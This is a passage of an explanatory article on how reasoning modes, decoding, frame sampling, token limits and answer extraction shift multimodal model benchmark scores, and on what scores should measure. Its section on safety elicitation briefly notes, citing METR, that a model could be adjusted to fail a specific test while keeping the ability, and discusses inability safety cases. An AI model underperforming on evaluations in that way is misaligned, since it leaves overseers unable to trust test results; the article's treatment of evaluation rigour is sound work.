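# How reasoning modes, decoding and input settings change the measured ability of multimodal AI models

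## What happens between a video file and a benchmark score?

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of data, such as text and pictures or sound, and usually replies in text. A *vision-language model* accepts text and images, and most recent ones also accept video as a series of still frames. An *omni-modal model* accepts text, images, video and audio. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses "omni-modal" in this sense, and *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) uses it in much the same way, to mean the joint processing of visual, auditory and textual input.

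Researchers compare these models using *benchmarks*, each of which is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the replies. Video-MME, a common video benchmark, has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, according to *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (2026). An *evaluation harness* is the software that feeds the questions to a model and scores its replies. Widely used harnesses include lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit for images and video, and lm-eval-harness for text.

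The outcome is a single number that depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran it. *Elicitation settings* are the evaluator's choices that affect what a fixed model shows: the prompt, the use of reasoning, the method for selecting each word, the output length limit, the processing of the input and any tools. Evaluators choose some of these deliberately, but many are defaults of the evaluation harness. In *Meta-Video*, Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues (2026) object that video researchers seldom inspect these defaults.

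Lee and colleagues print the record of a run on MVBench, a benchmark of fairly short clips. One question from that run shows where the choices lie. It begins "What happened after", and the correct option is A. The model replied "A. Ate the medicine.", the evaluation harness reduced that to the letter A, and the question scored 1. For the arithmetic, suppose the clip lasts thirty seconds and has a soundtrack.

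### From the file to the model's input

A compressed video file stores some complete frames, called keyframes, and for the rest mostly the changes from one frame to the next, so a program called a decoder has to rebuild the full sequence. Jahagirdar and colleagues name three commonly used decoders (decord, torchvision and torchcodec) that differ in how they calculate timestamps and handle variable frame rates. Two decoders can therefore return different frames for the same requested moment. If swallowing the medicine takes a fraction of a second, the choice of decoder could determine whether the model receives a frame that shows it.

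In the code that Alibaba's Qwen team publishes for its omni-modal model Qwen3-Omni, the parameter `use_audio_in_video` determines whether the model receives a video's sound. Without the sound, the model can only guess at questions about a voice or a noise. But the sound can also make a question about the pictures easier than its author intended, if a narrator happens to say the answer.

Evaluators next choose which frames to give the model. At thirty frames a second, the clip has 900, and the number they select is the *frame budget*. The MVBench record specifies 64 evenly spaced frames. Qwen set its own evaluations to two frames per second, which would give 60 frames for this clip and 7,200 for an hour-long film. The rule for spacing frames also matters. A larger budget is more likely to include the decisive moment, but the extra frames can distract a model that handles long inputs poorly.

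The processing software then shrinks any frame whose area exceeds a limit, often called `max_pixels`. A low limit can make the label on a medicine bottle unreadable, so the model gets a question about it wrong, while a high limit leaves room for fewer frames.

After that, the frames, sound and text must become *tokens*, the small units in which a model takes in and produces data. A text token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists 151,643 regular entries in that model's vocabulary. Pictures and sound have no such vocabulary, so separate neural networks called encoders convert them into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the text. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the preceding model, whose vision encoder cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges every two-by-two block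 of squares into one token, so each token covers 784 pixels. A frame of 200,704 pixels becomes 256 tokens, and a frame with three times that area becomes 768.

Sound uses far fewer tokens than video. Both models resample it to 16,000 measurements a second and turn it into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands over time. The audio encoder then produces one token for about every 80 milliseconds of sound in Qwen3-Omni, and every 40 in its predecessor. Thirty seconds of sound therefore takes 375 or 750 tokens, fewer than a single one of the larger video frames.

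The model also has to match each sound to the right picture. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the video into two-second chunks and places the pictures of each chunk before its sound. Qwen3-Omni gives every token a position number tied to absolute time, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) adds explicit timestamps. An evaluator cannot change these designs but can choose whether the frames enter as a video or as separate images. Jahagirdar and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, pools frames in pairs when it receives a video but not when it receives images, so 64 large frames become 24,576 tokens as a video and 49,152 as images. Separate images preserve detail that could help with a fine visual question, while pooling keeps a long input within the model's limits. Evaluators often make this choice unknowingly, because it depends on the *inference backend*, the program that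 runs the model. In the versions that Jahagirdar and colleagues examined, the Hugging Face backend processed the file as a video, while the vLLM backend turned the same file into images.

Every model also limits its total input. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts up to 256,000 tokens, which its developers say is enough for ten hours of audio or 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame per second. To fit a longer video, an evaluator has to drop frames or lower the resolution, which may remove the evidence for an answer.

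### From the input to a reply

The harness now adds the prompt: the question, the options and usually an instruction about form, such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." A *chat template* wraps all this in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Qwen's evaluation settings put the text after the video, sound or images and leave out the system prompt, a block of general instructions that can precede a conversation. Other evaluators put the question first, or repeat it on both sides of the video. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the question can influence how the model processes the frames only if it comes before them. A prompt that makes the task clear can raise the score, while a vague one can lower it by leading the model to give correct replies in a form that the harness fails to read.

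At this point the model either writes a long reasoning text before its answer (*thinking mode*) or answers with that setting switched off (*direct mode*). The reasoning field in the MVBench record is empty. Reasoning might have helped the model set out the order of events and avoid a mistake, or it might have drifted away from what the frames show and led to the wrong letter.

Whatever the mode, the model produces its reply one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the calculation repeats with that token added to the input. *Greedy decoding*, also called temperature 0, always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, and the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest among the other options, greedy decoding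 returns A every time, while sampling from these probabilities returns it half the time. Sampling therefore lowers the expected score where the model's first choice is right and raises it where the first choice is wrong. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) used greedy decoding so that no difference between two conditions could come from the decoding. That is a good reason, though Jahagirdar and colleagues note that even under greedy decoding the number of questions in a batch can alter the output, because it changes how the hardware carries out the arithmetic.

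The evaluator also sets a *token limit*, the most tokens the model may write in one response. The limit hardly matters when the model answers with a single letter, but in thinking mode the reasoning counts towards it, and a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer usually scores zero. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind (2026)* describes one remedy, used in a run of Qwen3-Omni with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If the model was still reasoning at that point, the researchers appended a sentence that closed the reasoning and let the model write up to 64 more tokens, so that there was always an answer to read.

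### From the reply to the score

The harness has to extract the letter from a reply such as "A. Ate the medicine." and compare it with the correct one. The extraction rule is another setting that can change the score. A rule that accepts only a bare letter would give this reply zero. A looser rule would find the A, but might also pick up a stray letter from a rambling reply and award a point by luck. *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* therefore reports results under both a strict and a permissive rule. Lee and colleagues instead use a small language model to compare the reply with the reference answer and judge whether it is correct.

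No rule can extract an answer from some replies, and evaluators disagree about how to score them. Al Nazi and colleagues leave these replies out of the accuracy calculation, while others count them as wrong. If a model answers 100 questions with 63 correct replies, 27 wrong ones and 10 unreadable ones, its accuracy is 70% (63 out of 90) under the first convention and 63% under the second.

The last step is averaging. The usual score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. But benchmarks have parts. Video-MME, for example, sorts its videos into short, medium and long. An evaluator who runs only the short videos, or who gives categories of different sizes equal weight, can raise or lower the overall score without changing any of the model's answers.

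### How evaluators switch thinking on and off

Thinking has the most varied controls of these settings. The simplest is a switch in the chat template. In Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, the evaluator turns thinking on by passing `enable_thinking=True`. The software then inserts a marker into a system turn at the start of the prompt, as Google's *Thinking mode in Gemma* explains, and the model has learned to respond to that marker with a block of reasoning. A separate function then splits the output into thoughts and answer, so that the harness doesn't score a letter in the reasoning as the answer.

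Leaving the marker out does not always turn thinking off. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* warns that the larger models may occasionally open a reasoning block anyway. For the 12B, 26B and 31B versions (the numbers give the size in billions of parameters), the template therefore also adds a *prefilled empty thinking block*, which consists of the marker that opens the reasoning followed directly by the marker that closes it. Because the reasoning already appears complete, the model goes on to the answer. The template does not add this block for the two smallest Gemma 4 models. *When2Think (2026)* also uses a prefilled empty block for its direct mode, following the format of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

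Models available only through an online service often have an effort level instead, such as "none", "minimal" or "high". The lowest level may not turn reasoning off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only tasks, lists the available settings as high and off for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and high and minimal for Gemini-3-Flash. An evaluator who reports both lowest settings as "no thinking" is comparing a model with reasoning turned off to one that may still reason.

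An evaluator can also write "Think step by step" or "Give the final answer directly" in the prompt. These instructions don't turn thinking mode on or off. Lei and colleagues deliberately combine prompt instructions with thinking mode settings. For instance, they ask for step-by-step reasoning with thinking mode off, so any reasoning appears in the ordinary reply.

If the evaluator doesn't set the thinking mode, a default applies, and defaults vary. Qwen3.5 models generally think by default, according to the copy of Qwen's documentation in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B*, but the small Qwen3.5-2B starts in direct mode, according to DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*. The Gemma 4 chat template in *fix*, a proposed revision on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, leaves thinking off unless someone requests it, but LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, turns it on by default. Readers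 therefore can't tell from a model's name alone which mode produced a score.

### Hybrid models and paired checkpoints

Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are *hybrid models*, meaning that the same weights (the numbers set by training) can be used either for thinking or for direct answers. *Trust, but Don't Verify (2026)* uses the term the same way and also applies it to the Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Other developers, or the same ones at other times, release *paired checkpoints*, which are two separately trained versions of a model, one for each mode. Qwen3-Omni, for example, has separate Instruct and Thinking downloads. They also differ in output, since Instruct can speak and Thinking produces only text. Al Nazi and colleagues write that the two share an architecture "but differ at inference", which could suggest a single model with a switch, though their weights are different.

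The distinction decides what a comparison can show. For a pair, write T for the Thinking checkpoint and I for the Instruct checkpoint. The gap between their scores then has two parts:

score(T, thinking) − score(I, direct) = [score(T, thinking) − score(T, direct)] + [score(T, direct) − score(I, direct)]

The first bracket is the effect of thinking on one fixed model, and the second is the effect of training the two models differently. An evaluator who runs each checkpoint only in its intended mode measures only the sum. From those two scores, the evaluator can't tell whether a gain of five points is seven from thinking and minus two from training, or one from thinking and four from training. In a hybrid model, T and I are the same weights, so the second bracket is zero and the gap is the effect of turning thinking on. That effect is specific to the hybrid model, because training one set of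 weights for both modes may make its direct mode weaker or stronger than that of a dedicated model.

Even with a hybrid model, an evaluator can isolate the effect of the reasoning mode only by keeping everything else constant, and developers' recommended settings differ between modes. For Qwen3.5-2B, the documentation that DeepInfra reproduces gives a temperature of 0.6 for thinking mode on most benchmarks, 1.0 for video and 0.7 for direct mode. For the Qwen3-Omni pair, Qwen's instructions call for greedy decoding with Instruct and the checkpoint's stored sampling settings with Thinking. An evaluator who follows this advice changes the decoding along with the mode, so the difference in scores reflects both.

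## What is the score meant to measure, and should every model get the same settings?

To choose among these settings, an evaluator needs to know what the score is for. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers noticed in machine-learning papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. GPT-5 averaged 44.0% on it at minimal reasoning effort and 53.9% at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 52.8%, so GPT-5 is about one point ahead of it at high effort and almost nine points behind at minimal effort. Both GPT-5 scores are correct, but they measure different things, and there are at least four things an evaluator could choose to measure.

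### Four targets

Researchers who study perception often want to measure what a model can do *without written reasoning*, meaning how much it gets out of an image while producing the answer itself. So does a company whose product must respond within half a second. This requires switching thinking mode off, but that is not always enough. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) switched thinking off, or down to the lowest level available, for all five of its models, but then instructed each one to write out its thoughts before every action. Its results therefore describe direct mode, but not answers without written reasoning.

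Someone choosing a product cares more about *default behaviour*, which is what an ordinary user gets without changing any settings. Default behaviour is a property of the product more than of the model. For example, Gemma 4's default mode depends on the software that runs it, so the same weights can have two default scores.

*Reachable ability* is the best performance anyone can get from a model with whatever prompt, thinking mode, token limit and tools suit it best. Safety evaluators usually want to measure this.

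The last target is *performance at a fixed cost*, where the cost may be tokens, seconds or money. GPTNT shows how much this can differ from the others. Parekh and colleagues built it on *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a video game in which one player can see a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. In the real-time version the bomb's clock runs while the models write, so every token costs time. In the paused version the clock stops while they write and advances by about three seconds for each turn of the player with the bomb. Each model played both roles on 110 bombs with a single puzzle each, and defused the following shares:

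| Model | Clock running | Clock paused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 4.5% | 12.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash comes first with the clock running and a distant third with it paused. Its real-time lead over Sonnet is only two bombs, which could easily be chance, but GPT-5.2's rise from 9 bombs to 42 when the clock is paused is far too large to be chance. The paused version also makes the players take strict turns, so pausing the clock may not account for the whole rise. Parekh and colleagues treat the paused results as an upper bound on what a pair of models can do without time pressure, but that bound holds only for the settings they used. Thinking was off and responses were limited to 1,000 tokens, so a model with room to reason at length might do better.

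People often call a score "suppressed" or "inflated" without saying what it is meant to measure. Suppose a vision-language model scores 48% without written reasoning, 55% in its developer's app, 63% with the best prompt and tools anyone has found, and 51% with a limit of 500 tokens per answer. The 55% score is correct as a measure of default behaviour, but it is suppressed by eight points as an estimate of reachable ability and inflated by seven as an estimate of ability without reasoning.

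Some score inflation is an error whatever the score is meant to measure. Selch and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the inconsistencies without showing it the figures or text, and it still chose correctly 57.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The wording of the options gave answers away. After the team rewrote the options in a uniform structured format, the model's score without the figures or text fell to 34.0%.

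### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb and has made an error of performance, whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence.

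Researchers can check whether a suspected obstacle is hiding an ability by removing it and testing again. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or that they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed infants puppet shows, which need no hand control, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, showing that they did know something about gravity. The same method can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that after such a test it is safer to say that the competence is missing.

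Many elicitation settings fit this picture. A model is like the baby with the toy when it misreads a label because the software shrank the frame, or loses a mark because the harness couldn't find the letter in its reply. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites experiments by Hu and Frank in which such side demands of a task masked what models could do.

Thinking mode is a harder case. Some people can do long multiplication only on paper because their working memory is limited. By Firestone's reasoning, the paper removes an obstacle, but someone who wanted to measure mental arithmetic would say that it changed the ability being tested. Both descriptions are reasonable. The distinction between competence and performance doesn't settle which one applies to written reasoning, so an evaluator still has to choose which ability to measure. Firestone acknowledges that the distinction's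 theoretical status is also debated.

The same choice applies to the human scores often reported beside a model's. *H-ARC* (2024) used paid online workers to measure how well people do on ARC, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. It cautions that the workers' average might have been different if they had been paid only for correct answers or put under more time pressure, and that a more durable measure of competence would be whether any human can solve each puzzle. An average like this measures typical performance under particular conditions, so it isn't equivalent to a model's best tuned result.

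### Why safety evaluators want the best a model can do

*Capability elicitation* means finding the prompts, settings, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance. It matters most when a low score would justify doing less to protect the public. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. The company sets a level of ability at which serious misuse could occur and ties it to a score on a set of test tasks. If its own staff can't get the model to that score, they can argue that misuse is implausible and that no further precautions are needed. The paper calls this argument an *inability safety case*.

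The weakness in the argument is that other people may try harder. Write S for all the ways of running the model that someone could realistically try, and T for the ways that the evaluator did try. Since T is part of S,

reachable ability = max of score(s) over all s in S ≥ max of score(s) over all s in T

The right-hand side is the test result, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. The difference between the two sides is the *elicitation gap*. A high score shows that the ability is there, and the evaluator can stop. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability or that the right prompt wasn't in T. Nobody can list everything in S, so the search is never complete. Shah and colleagues similarly concede that a bad actor "may put in much more effort than we do". They propose compensating for this in safeguard tests by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full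 knowledge of the defences.

The inequality applies to average scores over many runs. A single run can exceed the average by luck, and leaked answers can raise a score above anything the model could achieve on new questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several settings makes a lucky overestimate more likely. On 300 questions with a true accuracy of 50%, a score has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If an evaluator tries five equally good settings whose errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be about 3.4 points too high on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because the settings are tested on the same questions and their errors are correlated. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

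METR (2024), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes that remedy in its elicitation guidelines. The guidelines were written for autonomous agents, but most of the reasoning also applies to questions about images or video. METR gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do with moderate extra effort instead of testing it exactly as supplied. Someone might steal or download the model and then train it further. If millions of people have access, some will find prompts that the evaluator never thought of. And a developer could, in principle, adjust a model so that it fails the specific test but keeps the underlying ability, which is harder to hide if the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

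METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. *Spurious* failures, such as a refusal, a badly formatted answer or a bug that cuts off the question, have an easy fix that would work across nearly all tasks. Evaluators should repair these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix, so the evaluator tries to reduce them on the practice questions and then accepts whatever remains. *Tradeoffs* fall in between, where a fix for one task would cause trouble on another. One of METR's examples is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

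An unfinished answer can be a spurious failure or a real one, depending on whether the token limit was reasonable. If the evaluator set the limit too low by mistake, METR classes the failure as a bug, and bugs are always spurious. If the limit was reasonable and the model used its tokens badly, the failure may be a tradeoff and can count as real. Whether a limit is reasonable depends on what the score is meant to measure.

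The search has no natural end, so METR sets a stopping rule. Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure on the practice questions and either addressed all the major remaining kinds of failure or addressed the top five and found new ones still emerging. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added for future improvements is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score. METR describes all this as informed guesswork that it hasn't tested experimentally. Its *autonomy evals guide* also warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some of its failures as spurious. Overestimating is usually safer than underestimating when the score informs a safety decision, but it would make a product ranking inaccurate.

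### Why authors switch thinking off

Many evaluators report scores for models with thinking switched off, for several reasons. They would rarely do this if they only wanted to measure reachable ability.

One is *ablation*, removing a component to see what it contributes. Selch and colleagues reran three models without reasoning on the task of identifying an inconsistency from the relevant figure or passage. GLM 4.5V fell from 51.8% to 43.2%, InternVL3.5 8B from 49.5% to 40.6%, and InternVL3.5 38B from 54.4% to 40.4%. The last drop is 14 points, or about a quarter of the original score, and it reverses the model's ranking against its predecessor. InternVL3 38B, which doesn't have a reasoning mode in this study, scored 46.6%, so the newer model is about eight points better with reasoning and six points worse without it.

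The same kind of ablation on text lowers scores less when a model is already near the top of the scale. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), switching thinking off lowered GPT-5 from 98.7% to 93.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 98.7% to 90.9% on a 77-question law school admission test, differences of only four and six questions. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, thinking raised GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Opus 4's by 2.5.

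Other authors fix the mode because they are studying something else. *MOSAIC* (Tsang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where an assistant loses information from months of conversation that include pictures, videos and voice messages. An assistant has to store the material, find the relevant parts later, fit them into its input and then read them correctly. To separate these stages, the researchers used Gemini 3.5 as the reader throughout, at temperature 0 and with thinking disabled, and changed one earlier stage at a time on the same 784 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reader scored 0.783 with the original images, sound and video, and 0.690 with ordinary captions and transcripts in their place. Because the reader hadn't changed, the researchers could attribute the loss of about 0.09 to turning the media into text.

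A reader that always thinks is just as constant as one that never does, so constancy alone doesn't explain why thinking should be off. Given all the necessary facts in writing, the reader still scored only 0.846, and Tsang and colleagues attribute the missing 15 points to errors in reading and grading. A reader in thinking mode might make fewer of these errors. Thinking might also help more with captions than with pictures, or the reverse, which would change the nine-point loss. MOSAIC's results therefore describe how this pipeline behaves with a direct-mode reader. Tsang and colleagues compare complete systems separately, with each using its own intended components, and call the result "deployable capability", which is close to default behaviour.

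MOSAIC also uses "native" in two ways, neither of which concerns whether thinking is on. "Native evidence" means the original images, sound and video, which matches *native ability* when that means what a model can do from raw media without outside help. "Native end-to-end" means a system running with its own components, and some of those systems work only from text descriptions of the media.

The most common reason is probably the time and compute that reasoning takes. In early trials of GPTNT, models used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about a minute, or between a fifth and a third of the time available for the whole game. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a text-only study, made direct mode its default because thinking raised Qwen3-32B's main score only from 0.985 to 0.992. That justifies direct mode on a task the model has almost mastered,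 but not necessarily on harder ones. In a study of coding German tumour diagnoses, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), thinking took more than 100 times as long as direct answers, so the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the test data. Using a tenth of the questions makes the standard error about three times as large, so the thinking score is much less certain than the direct score.

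### The dispute over uniform settings

Once an evaluator has decided what to measure, giving every model the same settings seems like the obvious way to compare them fairly, because no model is tuned separately. Parekh and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6. They argue that tuning the temperature for each model would add "a model-specific degree of freedom" and mix up the quality of the tuning with the ability of the model. A developer can easily spend a week finding the best settings for its own model and five minutes on a competitor's, and the resulting gap will look like a difference in ability.

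The main objection to uniform settings is that a setting can suit one model and break another. Selch and colleagues used greedy decoding wherever they could, but InternVL3.5 needed a temperature of 0.6 to reason stably, and GPT-5's interface fixes the temperature at 1.0. Using greedy decoding for every model would have meant testing InternVL3.5 at a setting nobody would choose and leaving out GPT-5. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a text-only study that set out to use high temperatures, had a similar problem. Most models wrote incoherent text at 2.0. All the proprietary models were coherent at 1.5, but the study used 1.0 for the open ones, and one reasoning model accepted only its default temperature.

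Giving every model the same temperature may also not treat them equally. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have raw scores that differ by d, the odds in favour of the higher one at temperature τ are e^(d/τ) to 1. If the difference is 2 in one model and 0.5 in another, then at a temperature of 0.6 the first model picks the higher-scoring token about 97% of the time and the second about 70%, so the second model's answers are far more random.

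Even the uniform temperature in GPTNT came from a choice that favoured some models. Parekh and colleagues had found that at temperatures of 0.3 or below, models got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Among moderate values they chose 0.6, in line with advice for InternVL, the weakest model in their test. InternVL therefore ran at a temperature recommended for it, while the others may not have. Some settings weren't uniform. Parekh and colleagues left other sampling parameters at each provider's default, and they gave the proprietary models frames of 640 by 480 pixels but the two open models smaller ones. InternVL needed smaller frames to fit its input limit. Qwen3.5 could have taken the full size, but they shrank its frames too, to keep the open models comparable. Evaluators face the same choice between uniform and model-specific settings with the number of video frames, which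 can also change how models rank.

Models running in the same mode can also differ widely in how many tokens they use. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), which covers dialogue benchmarks, compared Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B in direct and thinking modes. In direct mode, their replies averaged 344 and 372 tokens respectively. With thinking on, Gemma wrote 3.7 times as much and Qwen 5.5 times as much, or roughly 1,270 and 2,050 tokens. Qwen therefore used about 60% more tokens than Gemma under the same setting, but Gemma still had the higher average score.

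Much of this dispute goes away once evaluators decide what the score should measure. To measure ability without written reasoning, they must run every model without it and check that none is reasoning anyway. To measure default behaviour, they must keep each model's own defaults, which rules out a common temperature. To compare models at a fixed cost, they must give each the same budget, but everything else can vary. Uniform settings are a mistake when the goal is to measure the best ability a model can reach. METR tells evaluators who have several versions of a model or its tools to use whichever performs best. Parekh and colleagues' policy is the opposite, but each policy is right for its own purpose.

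Unequal tuning is still a concern when measuring reachable ability, but an evaluator can address it by giving every model the same search rather than the same settings. Each model gets the same list of candidate temperatures, prompts and token limits, and the same practice questions for choosing among them. The final scores then come from questions not used in that choice. This takes more work, and it can't help where an interface locks the setting. An easier alternative is to report results for more than one configuration. *ThinkBit* (2026), a text-only study of compressed models, gives its thinking-mode results with greedy decoding and again with four samples at a temperature of 0.6, so readers can see whether a finding depends on the decoding.

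### A conclusion that reverses with the mode

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a text-only experiment whose success or failure depended on the reasoning mode used. Verma trained Qwen3-14B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and compared it with the original on AIME-24, a set of 30 competition math problems.

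| | Greedy, direct mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 45.8% |
| After training | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| Effect of training | +16.7 points | −23.6 points |

Verma had recorded the first column of results as a clear success before the second came in. Thinking raised the original model's score by almost 36 points but slightly lowered the trained model's score.

The thinking column deserves more weight than the direct column. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain in direct mode is an increase from three correct answers to eight. Verma attributes most of that gain to how the test extracted a single answer from each reply, not to better reasoning. The thinking scores are averages over several runs, and Verma reports that the loss is larger than its confidence interval. Repeated runs imply sampling, so at least one other setting probably changed along with the mode.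 This kind of training also doesn't always cause a loss. Lighter forms of it left the 14B model statistically indistinguishable from the original in thinking mode, and a 32B model gained five points.

One possible cause is that the trained model no longer finishes its reasoning within the length limit. That happened in *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), where a 4B Qwen3 model trained with Intuitor fell by an average of 11.3 points in thinking mode because many of its responses were too long, even with the limit raised to 38,000 tokens. Comparing the share of unfinished answers before and after training would show whether the 14B model had the same problem. If it did, a higher limit or a small change in training might restore some of the lost ability.

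Verma considers a comparison valid only when both models run in the same mode. This rule suits someone who has already decided how the model will run. Someone who wants to know the best each model can do should let each use its better mode, which is thinking for the original and direct for the trained one. Compared this way, training lowered the score by 19.1 points, a figure that appears in neither column.

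## What happens to scores on images when thinking is switched off?

Switching thinking off can cut a vision-language model's score by more than half on one set of images and slightly raise it on another. Scores fall most on puzzles that take many steps to solve. Models tend to score as well or better without thinking when they only have to read some text or find a matching picture. Most of the experiments changed something else along with the thinking mode, and in one comparison the mode may not have changed at all.

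### Large losses on puzzles

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Real-Bench*, wanted to know whether a model's skill at toy puzzles predicts its skill with real images. Their benchmark has 1,000 computer-generated puzzles, such as folding a flat pattern into a cube or finding the shortest route through a maze with locked doors, and 400 questions about photographs and video frames. They ran four models twice on all 1,400 questions:

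| Model | Thinking off | Main run | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 28.27% | 69.80% | +41.53 |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.41% | 38.50% | +11.09 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 18.25% | 24.20% | +5.95 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13.07% | 19.30% | +6.23 |

GPT-5.6-Sol lost about three-fifths of its score when it ran at effort "none" instead of the default effort used in the main run. The usage records show no reasoning tokens in the "none" run. A shortage of tokens can't explain the loss, because the token limit was larger with thinking off (32,768 against 16,384).

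Most of that loss came from the puzzles. With thinking off, the model earned about 581 fewer points over the whole benchmark. It could have lost at most about 238 of those on the 400 real-image questions, because that was all it earned on them in the main run, at one point per question. The puzzles therefore account for at least 343 of the lost points, or 59%.

The drop is unsurprising given how Liu and colleagues set the puzzles. One maze question needs a route of 46 moves, an invalid route gets no credit, and they told the model to answer directly without explaining its reasoning. With thinking off, the model therefore has to write the first move before it has written out any of its search for the rest. Scores might have dropped less if the prompt had let the model work through the puzzle in its ordinary reply.

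The Gemma comparison is the only one in which the thinking mode may not have changed. Liu and colleagues set `enable_thinking=False` for the direct run and left the setting at its default for the main run, but the software's recorded default was also False. Thinking was probably off in both runs, in which case the 11-point difference came from something else. The direct run used greedy decoding and a limit of 4,096 tokens, so decoding and answer length are the obvious possible causes.

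If those settings can change a score by 11 points, it's hard to be sure that thinking produced the six-point gains of the two smaller models. Step3-VL-10B, for example, also switched from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1.0, and its token limit rose from 16,384 to 40,960. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the gains as differences between complete configurations. They also suggest that models with stronger visual reasoning benefit more from thinking. Without Gemma, the evidence for this comes from only one strong proprietary model and two weaker open ones.

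### Scores that fall to the level of guessing

Some models seem to lose only a little without thinking because their scores had so little room to fall. Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *VisRes Bench*, used questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. On Level 1 the model sees a photograph with parts covered and picks the image that completes it. Level 2 uses a three-by-three grid of photographs in which each row follows a rule about colour, number or orientation, and the model has to fill an empty cell. Level 3 combines several properties. The table shows accuracy with thinking off and then on, except for GPT-5, which ran at low and then high effort:

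| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL 7B | 23.9% → 29.2% | 26.7% → 39.2% | 25.2% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 23.2% → 28.2% | 24.1% → 37.2% | 23.5% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23.6% → 31.2% | 28.3% → 46.8% | 24.0% → 31.4% |
| GPT-5 (low → high) | 31.4% → 32.6% | 47.0% → 49.8% | 32.9% → 34.4% |

With thinking off, the three open models score close to chance at every level. Turning it on raises their scores most on Level 2, by 12 to 19 points. The gain is smaller on Level 1, where five human participants averaged about 90%. MiMo-VL does not improve on Level 3, although Malagurski Törtei and colleagues describe the improvement from thinking as consistent.

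GPT-5 did nearly as well at low reasoning effort as at high effort, but its row can't show what happens without reasoning. Image size mattered more for this model. In a separate test, enlarging the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels a side added 11.3, 6.2 and 8.4 points on the three levels.

Two features of the design affect the open models' results in different directions. Qwen publishes Qwen3-VL as separate Instruct and Thinking checkpoints, so the Qwen rows probably reflect training as well as thinking. The researchers also marked a response wrong if it looped or reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer. Thinking might have helped more if all of those responses had finished.

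### Where direct mode keeps up or wins

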